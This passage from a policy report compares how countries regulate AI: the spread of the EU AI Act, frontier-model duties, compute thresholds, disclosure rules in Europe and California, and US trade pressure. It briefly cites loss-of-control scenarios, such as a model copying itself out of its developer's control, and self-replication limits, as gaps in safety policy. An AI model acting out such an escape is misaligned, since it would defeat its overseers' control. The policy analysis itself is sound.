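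Colombia would need officials who understand AI, can inspect it and can work with foreign regulators, and Arias Rivera doubts that the bill provides enough resources for this. The science ministry would become the national AI authority and could update the list of high-risk uses after a public consultation and issue binding recommendations about the risk level of particular systems. This would give it considerable influence over which companies face extra duties, and using these powers well would take a lot of expertise.

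A small Colombian lender might use an American developer's model to assess loan applications. If the law required the lender to explain or audit the model, the lender might be unable to comply because it couldn't see the training data or the developer's tests. A fine would then punish the lender for a problem only the developer could fix. Colombia also has much less leverage than the EU to demand documents from the developer.

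This is a good reason to be wary of the bill, but it doesn't show that a home-grown law would work better. Any law that required the same audits would need the same inspectors. A simpler law might suit Colombia better. It could, for example, require banks to give rejected borrowers a reason and let them ask a person to reconsider. A bank could do both without seeing inside the model, and an existing financial regulator could check that it did. Such a law could still borrow its definitions from the EU.

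Colombia might also use documents that developers had already prepared for Europe, as small medicines agencies use foreign assessments. But developers would have to share them, and someone in Colombia would have to be able to judge them. The bill's future was uncertain because the party that introduced it left government in August 2026.

South Korea is wealthy and had an AI safety institute before it passed its AI law, but it still struggled to define which systems the law covered. Poor countries will probably find this harder, though legislators in any country can create unclear duties if they rush.

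### Does the Act have few imitators?

CEPA argued that the Act was inspiring few other countries. It found only Canada and Brazil drafting similar frameworks, and described Peru as an exception. That count is now out of date because Canada's bill has lapsed, Vietnam and Kazakhstan have passed laws, Peru has issued detailed regulations and Chile's lower house has approved a bill. But CEPA was right that countries had not widely copied the full Act, and the later laws don't change this much.

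The disagreement is partly about what counts as copying. CEPA treats South Korea's law as a more growth-minded alternative to the EU's because its fines are small and it doesn't require outside audits. Park describes the same law as an imitation of the EU's with lighter duties. CEPA's description better fits how the law is enforced, while Park's better fits its structure. The difference in enforcement is probably more useful for policy experimentation, because it could show whether companies follow similar duties when penalties are low. But South Korea would have to collect evidence on compliance, and the first year is a poor test because fines are suspended.

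A count of national laws also leaves out the Act's effects on companies abroad. *The EU AI Act Beyond Europe* (Okoro and Radeljić, 2026) examines these effects in South Africa, Nigeria, Kenya and Egypt. If a European lender relies on a credit score produced in Lagos, the Nigerian company may fall under the Act directly. Even if it doesn't, the lender may demand evidence about testing and data quality in their contract. The study is based on laws, documents and hypothetical business cases, so it identifies likely effects but doesn't measure how many companies have changed their behaviour.

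Government AI strategies look much more alike than AI laws do. In August 2026, *Policy Convergence and Divergence Across National and Within Regional AI Strategies* reported that 95 of the 205 countries and territories searched had published a national AI strategy. The study excluded documents that were unavailable or not in English and kept 74 national documents, including updated versions, along with strategies from the EU, the African Union and the Nordic-Baltic region. Two researchers recorded which goals, approaches and principles appeared in each document and counted these themes by year.

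| Theme | National strategies that include it, out of 74 |
|---|---|
| Supporting national AI research | 71 |
| Ethical use of AI | 68 |
| Building national capacity | 61 |
| Becoming a leader in AI | 59 |
| Human rights as a goal | 23 |
| National security as a goal | 15 |

The study's results only weakly support its conclusion that the room for independent problem-solving on AI is narrowing. Almost any government would say it favours research and ethical AI, whether or not it had read another country's strategy. Counting whether a theme appears also can't distinguish a vague sentence from a funded programme. And fewer than 30 of the strategies focused on legislation and regulation, so the study mostly shows agreement about what governments hope to gain from AI and is weaker evidence that they share safety rules.

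African strategies matched their regional strategy most closely, on goals such as economic growth and data protection, though shared economic problems could explain some of the similarity.

### Why governments copied, and what they gave up

Norway followed the EU because of their market-access treaty. South Korea had no such obligation, and Park points out that it wasn't trying to join a single market with Europe. Its law came mostly from imitation, helped by a ministry that wanted to act quickly and campaigners who could point to the EU as a higher standard. The similar structure of Colombia's bill suggests imitation too, though the bill's supporters may have assessed the EU's approach more carefully than its critics acknowledge.

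Countries that copied the Act could not yet learn from its results on high-risk AI. South Korea's duties on high-impact AI took effect in January 2026, while the EU was still preparing to postpone its own duties on high-risk AI. European regulators may therefore be able to learn from South Korea, if it enforces its duties first.

There is less evidence for the other routes. The South Korean government considered American companies' views partly because it worried about trade disputes, but this pressure favoured lighter rules. African companies may follow EU rules when serving European customers, but that doesn't show their governments chose to rely on those rules.

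Copying the EU AI Act displaced home-grown alternatives in at least two countries. Brazil's Senate set aside a principles-based bill, and South Korea gave up "allow first, regulate later", which had been part of its AI policy since 2019. Both alternatives were lighter than the EU's approach, and neither was a new way of making AI safer. India, Japan and the UK are still trying light regulation, so other governments can learn from them how it works. South Korea has also kept much of its original approach in practice by keeping fines small and investigations rare.

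In countries such as Colombia, the EU's structure would mostly fill a gap. A government there might pass a long law, consider AI dealt with and never develop simpler rules that its own agencies could enforce. The world could lose some useful experiments this way too, but they are hard to count because nobody has proposed them yet.

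## How varied are the rules for the most capable AI models?

Countries that borrowed from the EU AI Act mostly adopted its approach to high-risk uses, such as hiring and lending. Very few adopted its separate duties for developers of general-purpose models, and most governments place no binding duties on those developers. National policies on the most capable models differ in many ways, but mostly in guidance, pending bills and definitions.

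### What twenty jurisdictions had adopted by July 2026

The most detailed comparison is by Schwab and colleagues. In June and July 2026 they searched the laws, guidance, strategies and bills of the EU and 19 other jurisdictions, from Japan to Nigeria. They kept documents that define general-purpose AI (or a type of it, such as generative AI) or that address risks specific to it, such as help with making biological weapons. That left 101 documents. They then recorded every provision in four areas:

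- assessing risks that could disrupt a whole sector or cause very serious harm
- testing models, or checking claims about them
- banning certain uses or capabilities, and detecting breaches
- reporting serious incidents

The dataset contains 382 provisions and 205 records of "confirmed absence", each meaning that a completed search found nothing. Where a search couldn't be completed, the coverage is marked as uncertain. Twenty jurisdictions and four areas make only 80 combinations, so the 205 records can't each be a separate national gap. In 60 of the 80 combinations, the jurisdiction has itself adopted or proposed at least one provision. South Africa, which withdrew its draft AI policy in April 2026, accounts for four of the 20 gaps.

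Most governments therefore have provisions on most of these subjects, but only 85 provisions, or 22%, are legally binding. The EU has 26 of these, Brazil 18, the UK 12 and South Korea 8, while ten jurisdictions have no binding provisions. Schwab and colleagues describe this pattern as convergence on form and divergence on force.

Even the binding provisions often apply to someone other than the developer. All 12 of the UK's binding provisions come from laws on online safety and on crime and policing, and none puts a duty on the provider of a general-purpose model. Brazil's govern, for example, how courts use AI and how campaigns distribute synthetic material. Japan has no binding provisions because none of its statutes, including the AI Promotion Act now in force, deals specifically with general-purpose AI.

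Some totals depend on whether one counts EU and local law. France and Germany have added no binding rules but must obey the EU's AI Act, and the only binding provisions in the United Arab Emirates come from a financial free zone in Dubai. If those rules count, seven jurisdictions rather than ten have no binding provisions. Ten jurisdictions have no duty to report serious incidents, or eight if EU law counts for France and Germany. Sixteen have provisions in at least three areas, or 15 if EU law does not count for Germany.

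Governments have also arranged their rules in different ways. Schwab and colleagues identify six patterns.

| Arrangement | Examples |
|---|---|
| One general AI law, with detailed rules under it | South Korea |
| EU law, plus national guidance and strategies | France, Germany |
| Many separate documents, mostly guidance, and no general AI law | UK, Australia |
| A national strategy, with a general law still pending | Kenya |
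| Binding rules in particular sectors or places, and guidance for everything else | Taiwan, United Arab Emirates |
| A single bill, with nothing in force | Chile, Nigeria |

These counts have limitations. Schwab and colleagues usually made one record for each section of a document, so a government that spreads its advice over twenty sections scores higher than one that puts the same advice in two. They based their four areas partly on the AI Act, so it is unsurprising that the EU covers them best. They chose the jurisdictions deliberately, so the percentages don't describe middle powers in general. They also left out defence and national security, where a government might well keep its rules on weapons secret.

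The study also records what documents require, but practice can be stricter. A Japanese expert told the researchers that companies there take ministry guidance to mean "obey". In the United Arab Emirates, a bank that ignores the central bank's guidance on AI risks losing its licence. Some governments can therefore demand more than the 22% figure suggests, though mostly from banks, government suppliers and other companies they already supervise.

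### What happens after a bad test result?

Testing is among the most common subjects, with 136 provisions in sixteen jurisdictions. Only six are binding, and only two of those apply to the company that built the model, one in the AI Act and one in South Korea's AI law. Schwab and colleagues write in their abstract that no jurisdiction outside the EU puts a binding evaluation duty on a developer, but their own count includes the South Korean article.

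Of these 136 provisions, 90 let organisations assess themselves and 30 allow for an independent third party, with some offering a choice. Governments also tend to name a kind of test without stating what result would count as a pass. "Human uplift" testing measures how much a model adds to what a person could already do, which is arguably the most important question for biological weapons, but only two provisions in the sample call for it.

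Eleven jurisdictions have a public body that evaluates AI models, but only the EU's AI Office can act on what it finds. It can demand information, require a developer to reduce a risk, and restrict or withdraw a model from the market. If the UK's AI Security Institute found that a new model gave dangerous help with a biological weapon, it could tell the developer and publish a warning, but it could not order a fix or delay the release. The developer might well cooperate, since it voluntarily let the institute test the model, but voluntary access is least reliable for the developers that governments have most reason to worry about.

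Bans and incident-reporting rules have similar gaps. Of 127 prohibitions, 90 target a use, 24 a capability and 13 an outcome, and more than half don't specify who would detect a breach. Only three of the 27 provisions on reporting serious incidents set both a deadline and a penalty. Two of these are EU law, and the third applies to Brazil's courts. In July 2026, only EU law in the sample required providers of general-purpose models to report serious incidents, although South Korea was consulting on a rule that might create a similar duty.

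### Is this useful variety?

Countries define general-purpose AI in different ways but impose largely similar duties on it. They could learn most from each other if they shared definitions and varied the duties. Seventeen jurisdictions have 52 definitions among them. Only eight of these use the term "general-purpose AI", while 27 use "generative AI", which describes what a system produces but indicates little about how capable it is.

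Governments also describe the risk of people losing control of an AI system in incompatible ways. Ethics documents from the United Arab Emirates say that AI should not autonomously hurt or deceive humans. New South Wales asks its agencies about kill switches and limits on self-replication. India's guidelines call for human approval of critical actions, and the EU's code of practice describes when a developer should not proceed. Counts of breaches under these four sets of rules would therefore measure different things.

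The variety in who does the testing is more promising. The EU requires developers to test their own models, while the UK, Japan and Canada are building public bodies that test models themselves. Singapore and India publish testing methods for others to use, and Australia and the Emirates rely largely on public purchasers and existing supervisors. Comparing these approaches could show, for example, whether state testers find dangerous flaws that developers miss. But for the most capable models, these governments often test the same few products from the same few companies. If one government finds a flaw, the developer may fix it everywhere, which would improve safety but make it hard to tell whose system worked best.

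There is hardly any variety in binding duties on developers. Outside South Korea, countries have borrowed the EU's high-risk category, but none in the sample has adopted its category of general-purpose models by name, so copying can't have narrowed this part of policy much. Followership could still have narrowed it by leading governments to do nothing, and Switzerland is a fairly clear case. Expert review of the Swiss results attributed the lack of rules to reliance on the AI Act's reach beyond the EU.

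A Canadian expert attributed Canada's preference for sector-specific rules to its priority on commercialising AI. Many governments may doubt that they could enforce a duty against a developer they can't license or tax. Such doubts don't always prevent legislation, since South Korea legislated despite having no frontier developer, but South Korea is also a large market with a strong technology industry.

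Bills in Brazil, Chile, Kenya and Nigeria would create binding duties to assess and test models, but none had passed when Schwab and colleagues finished their search. If two of them became law, the number of jurisdictions with such duties would double. Until then, most of the apparent diversity in approaches to frontier models comes from a few governments having enforceable rules while many have none.

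### One model, three thresholds

Compute thresholds are easier to compare than definitions because they are numbers. In the sample, only the EU and South Korea use them. Schwab and colleagues excluded California because it is not a middle power. A model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations would be at five times the EU's threshold and half of South Korea's and California's.

EU law presumes that this model carries systemic risks, so the developer has to assess and reduce those risks, test the model, and report serious incidents. The developer can rebut the presumption by showing that, exceptionally, the model doesn't present systemic risks. South Korea's extra safety duties and California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) don't apply to the model.

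| Training computation | EU | South Korea | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10²⁴ operations | No presumption of systemic risk | Outside the class | Not a frontier model |
| 5 × 10²⁵ operations | Presumption of systemic risk, which the developer can rebut | Outside the class | Not a frontier model |
| 2 × 10²⁶ operations | Presumption of systemic risk, which the developer can rebut | In the class only if it meets two more conditions | Frontier model |

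South Korea's two further conditions are that the model is state of the art and that its possible effects are severe enough. A model trained with 2 × 10²⁶ operations could therefore be in South Korea's class when new but drop out once better models appear, if officials retest it. In California, any model above the threshold is a frontier model, but the heaviest duties apply only to "large" developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million.

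Comparing countries with different thresholds is a poor way to learn where to set the threshold for models sold everywhere. If a developer offers a model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations in Paris, Seoul and San Francisco, it has to assess the model for the EU, and users in all three cities may benefit. The difference in thresholds matters more for who learns about the risks, because the South Korean government can't use its threshold rules to demand an assessment of this model. Researchers could learn more from models sold in South Korea but not in Europe, though there may be few of those near the frontier.

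All three laws also use training computation as a proxy for capability. *The EU's Real AI Leverage* (Christoph, 2026) explains that the EU's threshold is based on the assumption that the models needing the most computation are the most likely to pose systemic risks. If developers find ways to build dangerous models with much less computation, those models will fall below all three thresholds. The EU and South Korea have some protection because their authorities can also designate individual models for extra duties. But someone has to notice the model first, and a threshold is useful because it lets officials decide which models to examine without testing every one.

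### Can a developer keep EU safeguards in Europe?

People in different countries can get the same protection even if their national laws differ. If a developer changes its model to satisfy the EU and sells that model worldwide, people in Kenya and Canada benefit even if their own countries pass no similar law. This *de facto* Brussels effect would make the gaps in national law less dangerous, though it would also spread any mistake in the EU's approach.

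How varied the rules are for the most capable models depends largely on the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice of July 2025, to which nearly 1,000 participants contributed (Hill, *EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, 2025). Signing is voluntary, and developers can use the code to show that they comply with the AI Act. Those that don't sign must still obey the Act (Chatham House, *The EU's new AI code of practice has its critics*, 2025), but they can choose another way of doing so. Meta said in July 2025 that it would not sign. The EU has since removed the European Commission's power to make a code generally valid, so the code's detailed commitments apply only to signatories.

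Christoph expects developers to complete the full paperwork only for Europe, while Iradukunda expects the code's safety measures to spread worldwide because they apply to the model itself. Each seems to be right about a different part of the code.

| What a signatory may have to do | Could it do this only for Europe? |
|---|---|
| Remove dangerous material from the training data | Only by training a second model |
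| Protect the model's weights from theft | Hardly, since one stolen copy can be used anywhere |
| Test the model for dangerous capabilities | It needs only one set of tests, but it could ignore the results elsewhere |
| Filter users' questions and the model's answers | Yes, by switching the filter on by location |
| Send risk assessments and incident reports to a regulator | Yes |

Filters can be an important safeguard against misuse, but they fit Iradukunda's argument poorly because a company can change them without changing the model. A company might still use them worldwide because someone in another country could use an unfiltered version to attack Europe, or because a scandal anywhere would hurt its reputation, but it has no technical need to do so.

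If the EU's requirements are expensive enough, a developer can also launch a model elsewhere before bringing it to Europe. Other countries would then get the model before the developer had done the work that the EU requires.

How far the EU's approach to paperwork spreads should depend on how much staff time it saves developers. In *The EU's Real AI Leverage*, Christoph imagines a compliance team choosing between a package for Europe alone and one that other regulators could use too. Suppose the European package takes 10 months of staff time, and four other countries each want a report that would take 3 months to write separately or 1 month to adapt from the European one. The total would be 22 months with separate reports and 14 with adapted ones, so the developer has a good reason to use the EU's format everywhere.

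If the four countries require nothing, the option that takes the least work is to spend 10 months on Europe and send the others nothing. Schwab and colleagues found something close to this. The EU's documents will therefore probably spread only if other governments ask for them, which they could do without writing a complete AI law.

Experience with earlier EU laws supports Christoph's point about paperwork. *Is the EU AI Act reviving the Brussels Effect?*, an opinion article in The Brussels Times, says that some American companies responded to EU platform rules by changing only their European services. OpenAI has had a separate European privacy policy even under the GDPR, the usual example of a rule that companies apply worldwide. That policy is among the documents in *A Longitudinal Measurement of Privacy Policy Evolution for Large Language Models*.

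Iradukunda's argument is plausible for changes to the model, but it still needs a direct test. Researchers could send the same model the same dangerous requests from accounts in Paris and Nairobi, and repeat the test as EU enforcement develops. Identical answers would show that the safeguards were global, though not necessarily because of the EU. A difference would be strong evidence that the company varied its safeguards by market.

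The EU also has to enforce its own rules for any of this to matter. The AI Office gained enforcement powers over new models in August 2026, but according to Hill it has to wait another year for powers over models already on the market. Prović (2025), in *From Code to Compliance*, thought the code's success would depend on political will and the capacity to enforce it. Iradukunda worried that the AI Office had too few resources, so developers could end up leading the code's implementation. In September 2026 the law firm Slaughter and May (2026) still found many of the issues most important to model providers unclear.

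### How many foreign companies cite the AI Act?

The broadest evidence on company behaviour comes from the Thomson Reuters Foundation, a charity linked to the news and information company. Its AI Company Data Initiative collects what companies disclose about their use of AI. Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO's *Responsible AI in Practice* (2026) is based on this data, which Digital Watch's *Corporate AI governance gaps highlighted in UNESCO report* describes as a mix of public disclosures and survey answers.

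A separate analysis by the foundation covers 2,973 companies. Euronews reports that 47% of the companies that cite the AI Act are headquartered outside the EU, which the foundation treats as evidence of a Brussels effect. It adds that the effect "is not yet broad-based".

This percentage is based on a small number of companies. Only 13% of the 2,973 companies in the sample have a formal AI governance framework, and 53% of those, or about 205, refer to the Act. About 96 of the 205 are outside the EU, which is 3% of the sample. Of those 96, 35% are American, or about 34 companies.

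The 47% is also hard to judge without knowing how many companies in the sample are European, because it could be consistent with a large difference between EU and non-EU companies. If 80% of the sample were outside the EU, for example, about 4% of the non-EU companies would cite the Act, compared with about 18% of the EU companies.

A citation doesn't show why a company mentioned the Act. Euronews writes that the non-EU companies have no legal obligation to follow it, but also that it applies to companies whose AI systems are used in the EU. An American firm that sells hiring software in Germany may cite the Act because it has to comply. That would be extraterritorial application, in Greenleaf's terms, and the firm might change nothing for its customers in Brazil. About 40% of the non-EU companies citing the Act are in information technology, and many of these probably sell to Europeans.

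Citing the Act also doesn't show that a company has changed its products. According to Thomson Reuters, 72% of the companies in the main report do no AI impact assessments, and fewer than one in ten assess ethical or human rights effects. Companies that cite the Act may do better, but they may also have been more careful before it existed. According to Loyens & Loeff's *Artificial intelligence*, most of the Act's obligations, including those for stand-alone high-risk systems, won't apply until 2027 or 2028. Many companies could therefore cite it now without yet having to do much.

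Even when companies make changes the Act would require, the EU may not be the cause. In 2022 Brookings expected the Act to make most websites and apps worldwide tell people when they are talking to a chatbot. Chatbots on Chilean shopping sites now do this, but an expert interviewed by Schwab and colleagues attributed the change to a recommendation by Chile's consumer agency that companies had at first resisted.

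The foundation's data are even less informative about frontier models, because nearly all of the 2,973 companies use AI without building such models. The more relevant detail for developers is that Microsoft, Google, OpenAI and xAI have aligned with parts of the EU's code. The foundation attributes this to their wish to keep access to the European market.

### What developers must disclose in Europe and California

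Frontier developers face rules in California as well as the EU. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, was the first American state law aimed at them. It overlaps a good deal with the safety chapter of the EU's code.

| | EU code of practice | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Legal force | Voluntary, but signatories use it to meet binding duties | Binding |
| Overall safety plan | Safety and Security Framework, which goes to the AI Office | Frontier AI framework, which large developers publish |
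| Report on a new model | Detailed Model Report, which goes to the AI Office | Transparency report, which developers publish |
| Incidents | Reports to the AI Office, with deadlines that depend on severity | Reports to the state's emergency services office |

The AI Office will probably learn more than the Californian public does. Developers must explain in a Model Report how they assessed and reduced the risks, and the office can ask for more. But the code requires signatories to publish only summaries, and only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. SB 53 requires publication by default, although developers can remove trade secrets and details that would endanger security.

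For a middle power, California's law may therefore be more useful than the EU's stricter one. An official in Nairobi can read a framework on a developer's website, but has no right to see the Model Report that the developer sends to Brussels. Even with the framework, the official couldn't tell what the developer had left out or punish it for breaking its promises.

The two regimes also classify harms differently. SB 53 concerns "catastrophic risk", broadly the risk that a single incident causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Neither this term nor SB 53's "critical safety incident" has a direct EU counterpart, according to a 2026 comparison by Gomez and others, cited by Schwab and colleagues. A combined count of European and Californian incidents could therefore be misleading.

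But the two regimes share some weaknesses. Gomez and others found that neither requires developers to report near misses or has a way to combine related incidents that are individually too small to report. If five developers each noticed the same kind of minor failure, regulators under either regime could miss the pattern. A country that copied either regime would also copy these gaps.

### Safety policies that started with the developers

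Large developers had similar safety policies before the EU's code or SB 53 existed. Mengesha compares the policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Each company defines levels of dangerous capability, tests its models for them, and promises stronger safeguards or a delay if a model reaches one. The companies use different names for the levels, but their method is much the same.

Companies and regulators influence each other. In the talk *The EU Code of Practice*, Campos (2025), founder of the risk-management organisation SaferAI, described earlier work that combined frontier developers' practices with conventional risk management, and said the code had largely improved on it. If the code contains much of what leading developers were already doing, their compliance will look like a Brussels effect even where they have changed little.

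Starting from company practice has advantages, because developers know their models better than any ministry does and can apply a method they already use more quickly than a new one. But it also means that three companies' assumptions can end up in the safety plans of every country that uses their models. According to Mengesha, Anthropic's policy even allowed it to lower some safeguards if another developer reached a dangerous capability without them.

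Mengesha mainly criticizes these policies for concentrating on preventing disasters and covering much less about how companies, governments and others would respond together if prevention failed. The policies also treat hazards separately and lack clear plans for, for example, a cyberattack that disrupts safety systems in a biology laboratory, or a model that copies itself out of its developer's control but fails to improve itself. Middle powers could write quite different AI laws and still be unprepared for these cases if they all left the response to the same developers.

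## Do pressure from Washington and delay in Brussels move other countries together?

Followers can copy a lead regulator when it loosens or postpones its rules, as well as when it tightens them. In 2025 and 2026 the United States pressed other governments to go easier on American technology companies, and the EU postponed much of its AI Act. Several middle powers dropped or delayed AI rules in the same period, but the timing and their stated reasons suggest that they were mostly not following either leader.

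### What Washington asked for

US pressure has mostly concerned digital taxes, online platforms and competition rules. In June 2025 President Donald Trump broke off trade talks with Canada over its tax on large digital companies, and Canada dropped the tax two days later. That August Trump threatened tariffs and limits on chip exports against countries with digital taxes or platform rules that Washington considered discriminatory against American companies. The pressure involved AI rules more directly when Howard Lutnick linked relief from steel and aluminium tariffs to further changes in the EU's digital laws.

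Some of these demands are now in trade agreements. In a joint statement of August 2025, the EU and the US committed to address "unjustified digital trade barriers", and the EU said it intended to buy $40 billion of American AI chips and match US security requirements for them. South Korea promised in November 2025 that its rules on digital services, including online platforms, would not discriminate against American companies or create unnecessary barriers for them. Malaysia agreed in October 2025 not to require American companies to hand over source code to do business there. It also agreed to consult Washington before signing any digital trade agreement that threatened essential US interests.

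None of these commitments mentions testing AI models or reporting incidents. Malaysia's source-code clause comes closest, because a law that lets safety inspectors read a developer's code before a product goes on sale might breach it. But testers mostly need to question a model and see how it behaves, which the clause doesn't prevent. South Korea's promise is vaguer and could have more effect, because a ministry drafting an AI law can't be sure what Washington will call an unnecessary barrier.

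### What Pax Silica requires

Pax Silica is a US-led group of countries that cooperate on the supply chains behind AI, from minerals to chips and data centres. Seven countries launched it in December 2025, according to ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026). Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) counts 24 signatories, including the EU, which joined in late June 2026 after France had at first opposed it. (ITIF counts 25.)

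The *Pax Silica Declaration* commits its signatories to very little. They "intend" to strengthen cooperation on investment security, "encourage" joint work on parts of the supply chain and "understand the importance" of protecting sensitive technology. It mentions frontier models once, in a list of possible areas for cooperation. A government could sign it and still require every developer to pass a safety test.

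A second text, the *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership*, does concern regulation. The 35 countries that signed it in June 2026 say they "aim to champion a pro-growth regulatory environment" for AI. MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026) describes this as a commitment to pro-growth policies over strict regulation. The statement itself is milder, since it never mentions strict regulation and calls for companies to be able to "test, deploy, and scale secure and trusted AI ecosystems". A minister could quote it to oppose a new AI law, but it doesn't forbid any particular rule.

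Ten countries, including India, Japan, South Korea and the UK, then signed the San Francisco Declaration in November 2026. According to *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (Combs, 2026), the declaration is meant to help combat the unauthorised transfer or misuse of technology. This overlaps with AI safety because someone who steals a model can run it without the developer's safeguards. Common rules have a clear advantage here because model theft is a weakest-link problem.

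The pressure to choose sides may matter more than any of these texts. In August 2026 Reuters reported on a draft letter from the US State Department to the 35 countries, but could not establish whether the department would send it. According to Brookings, the draft says that signing the Pax Silica Declaration is incompatible with membership of "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". In *Pax Silica*, Stanciuc (2026) reads this as a warning not to join China's rival AI framework as well. Brookings points out that the draft never names China, so Washington could also use it against a group that middle powers set up among themselves.

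### Access to American models

Washington can exert more pressure through its control over exports. In February 2026 it offered other countries American technology to build "sovereign" AI while rejecting global governance of AI, according to the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026).

Four months later, a US directive required Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone until the government lifted the controls. Brookings' *The Trump administration's embargo on Anthropic's latest models* argues that this undermined the administration's own plans to export American AI.

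The directive showed that a hospital or bank in Tokyo could lose access to a model overnight because of a decision in Washington. Although it contained no request for other countries to change their AI rules, a government that fears such a loss may avoid rules that could annoy the United States. This caution would be hard to detect, because there would be no withdrawn bill as evidence of it.

### What the EU postponed

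The European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI on 19 November 2025. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, it entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the AI Act's main duties for high-risk systems were due to apply.

| Part of the AI Act | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Duties for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as hiring software | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
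| Duties for high-risk AI built into regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| National regulatory sandboxes | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2027 |
| Marking AI-generated content, for systems already on the market | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| Ban on AI that makes sexual images of real people without consent, or child sexual abuse material | None | 2 December 2026 |
| Duties for general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |

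The package added a ban as well as postponing duties. It also removed machinery from the Act's direct scope, leaving the Commission to write AI requirements under the separate machinery law. The content of most high-risk duties stayed the same, which is why Verfassungsblog dismissed the changes as more cosmetic than real.

The Omnibus delayed the high-risk duties, which govern how companies use AI, but not the rules for the most capable models. The Commission began enforcing those rules in August 2026 as planned. A middle power that relies on the EU to supervise frontier developers therefore lost little from the delay, but one that had copied the high-risk duties was now ahead of the EU in imposing them.

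The Council of the EU (2026), which represents the member states' governments, presented the package as a way to simplify rules and make Europe more competitive. The technical standards meant to let companies show compliance also weren't ready. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, reports that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published the first standards only in October 2026, more than two months after the duties would have begun.

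American pressure may have made the delay easier to agree on, but the missing standards would have been a good reason for it anyway. Lutnick's complaint can't have prompted the Commission's proposal because it came afterwards, though American companies and officials had been criticising the Act for much longer.

### Did other countries follow?

If middle powers were following Brussels, we would expect them to have softened their rules after the EU announced its delay. The evidence would be stronger if they had also mentioned the delay. The order of events only partly fits this pattern.

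| When | Who | What happened | Stated reason or circumstance |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | Canada | The Artificial Intelligence and Data Act lapsed | The parliamentary session ended |
| Mid-November 2025 | South Korea | The ministry announced that it would suspend fines for at least a year | Companies needed time to prepare |
| 19 November 2025 | EU | The Commission proposed the Omnibus | Missing standards, competitiveness |
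| December 2025 | Australia | The government dropped its plan for mandatory rules on high-risk AI | Existing laws should be used first |
| 2026 | Brazil | The lower house postponed its vote on the AI bill | National elections in October |

Canada's bill lapsed two weeks before Trump returned to office and ten months before the Commission's proposal, so neither event can have caused the lapse. Canada also stayed outside Pax Silica. Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* lists its absence, along with Mexico's, among the criticisms of the group.

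Australia fits the theory best on timing alone, because its decision came two weeks after the EU proposed the Omnibus. But its Productivity Commission, which advises the government on economic policy, had already recommended a pause in August 2025, so the idea didn't originate with the Omnibus. The Omnibus may still have reassured ministers that they wouldn't look reckless.

South Korea announced its grace period shortly before the Commission published its proposal. Korean officials would have known that Brussels was considering a delay, since companies had been asking for one for months. They were also finishing a trade deal with the United States that month, so American pressure could have contributed. But the government had a simpler reason, which was that companies still didn't know which of their systems the law covered.

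South Korea has since acted independently. Its law took effect in January 2026, almost two years before the EU's duties for stand-alone high-risk systems will apply. Amendments that took effect in July directed public bodies to consider AI products first when buying and provided help for people who struggle to use AI, according to Edaily's *AI기본법 시행 반년…'세계 두 번째' 타이틀 뒤 남은 과제는* (2026). These changes promote AI but don't copy the EU's delay. 이 and 남 (2026) reported in *EU AI법 집행 본격화…"국내 영향 제한, 대응은 필수"* that when the EU started enforcing its rules on general-purpose models, people in the Korean industry expected little extra effect at home because South Korea's own law already applied.

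South Korea may become a model for other countries. 심 (2026), in *AWS "한국 AI 기본법, 글로벌 규제의 참고 사례"*, reports that Amazon's cloud business sees the country's preference for guidance over penalties as a useful reference for AI regulation worldwide. Amazon has an interest in light penalties, so its view is better evidence of what companies want than of whether the approach is effective.

Other countries moved in the opposite direction. Vietnam passed its AI law in December 2025, after the EU had proposed its delay, and brought it into force the following March. Colombia's lower house was considering an EU-style bill in August 2026, just after the Omnibus took effect. None of the countries in the table chose the EU's new date, 2 December 2027, for its own high-risk duties. Because that date is arbitrary, a match would have been good evidence of copying.

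The similar timing probably has more to do with shared worries. Governments were hearing from companies, often the same ones, that AI rules would drive away investment, and they could see how fast other countries were building data centres. They may have loosened their rules for the same reasons as the EU, rather than because the EU did.

### Brazil's digital competition bill

On 3 December 2026 Brazil's lower house passed a bill that Washington had called a trade barrier. The bill would give Cade, the competition regulator, a new department for digital markets. Cade could designate large companies as "systemically relevant" and impose special obligations on them without proof that they had broken the law. Only groups with annual revenue above 50 billion reais worldwide or 5 billion reais in Brazil could be designated, according to the Câmara dos Deputados' *Câmara aprova projeto que regulamenta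 concorrência de mercados digitais*. Google, Apple, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft would meet those thresholds.

Brazil's digital markets bill resembles the EU's Digital Markets Act, and an industry group representing Google, Amazon and Meta complained that it reproduces the European model, according to La Nación's *Cámara baja del Congreso brasileño aprueba regulación de mercados digitales*. The Brazilian government instead cites Germany, Japan and Britain as examples, and it collected about 300 contributions from 72 participants before drafting the bill. Even if the result looks European, looking at several foreign laws and consulting at home is closer to learning than to followership.

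American pressure seems to have slowed Brazil's Big Tech antitrust bill. The government sent it to Congress in September 2025 but paused it in August 2026. *Brazil Shelves Big Tech Antitrust Bill Under US Pressure* (Silva, 2026) attributes the pause to US tariff threats, manoeuvres by the opposition and industry lobbying. By the end of October, the government wanted the bill passed by December (The Rio Times, *Brazil Pushes Big Tech Rules Before Year-End*, 2026). President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva had won re-election in between, so the election could explain both the pause and the restart.

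Brazil had already been through several rounds of US tariffs, and Washington was considering more. A threat may be less persuasive to a country already under much of the threatened penalty. Brazil also has a large economy, so its defiance doesn't mean that Malaysia or Kenya could do the same. The Senate could still reject or weaken the bill.

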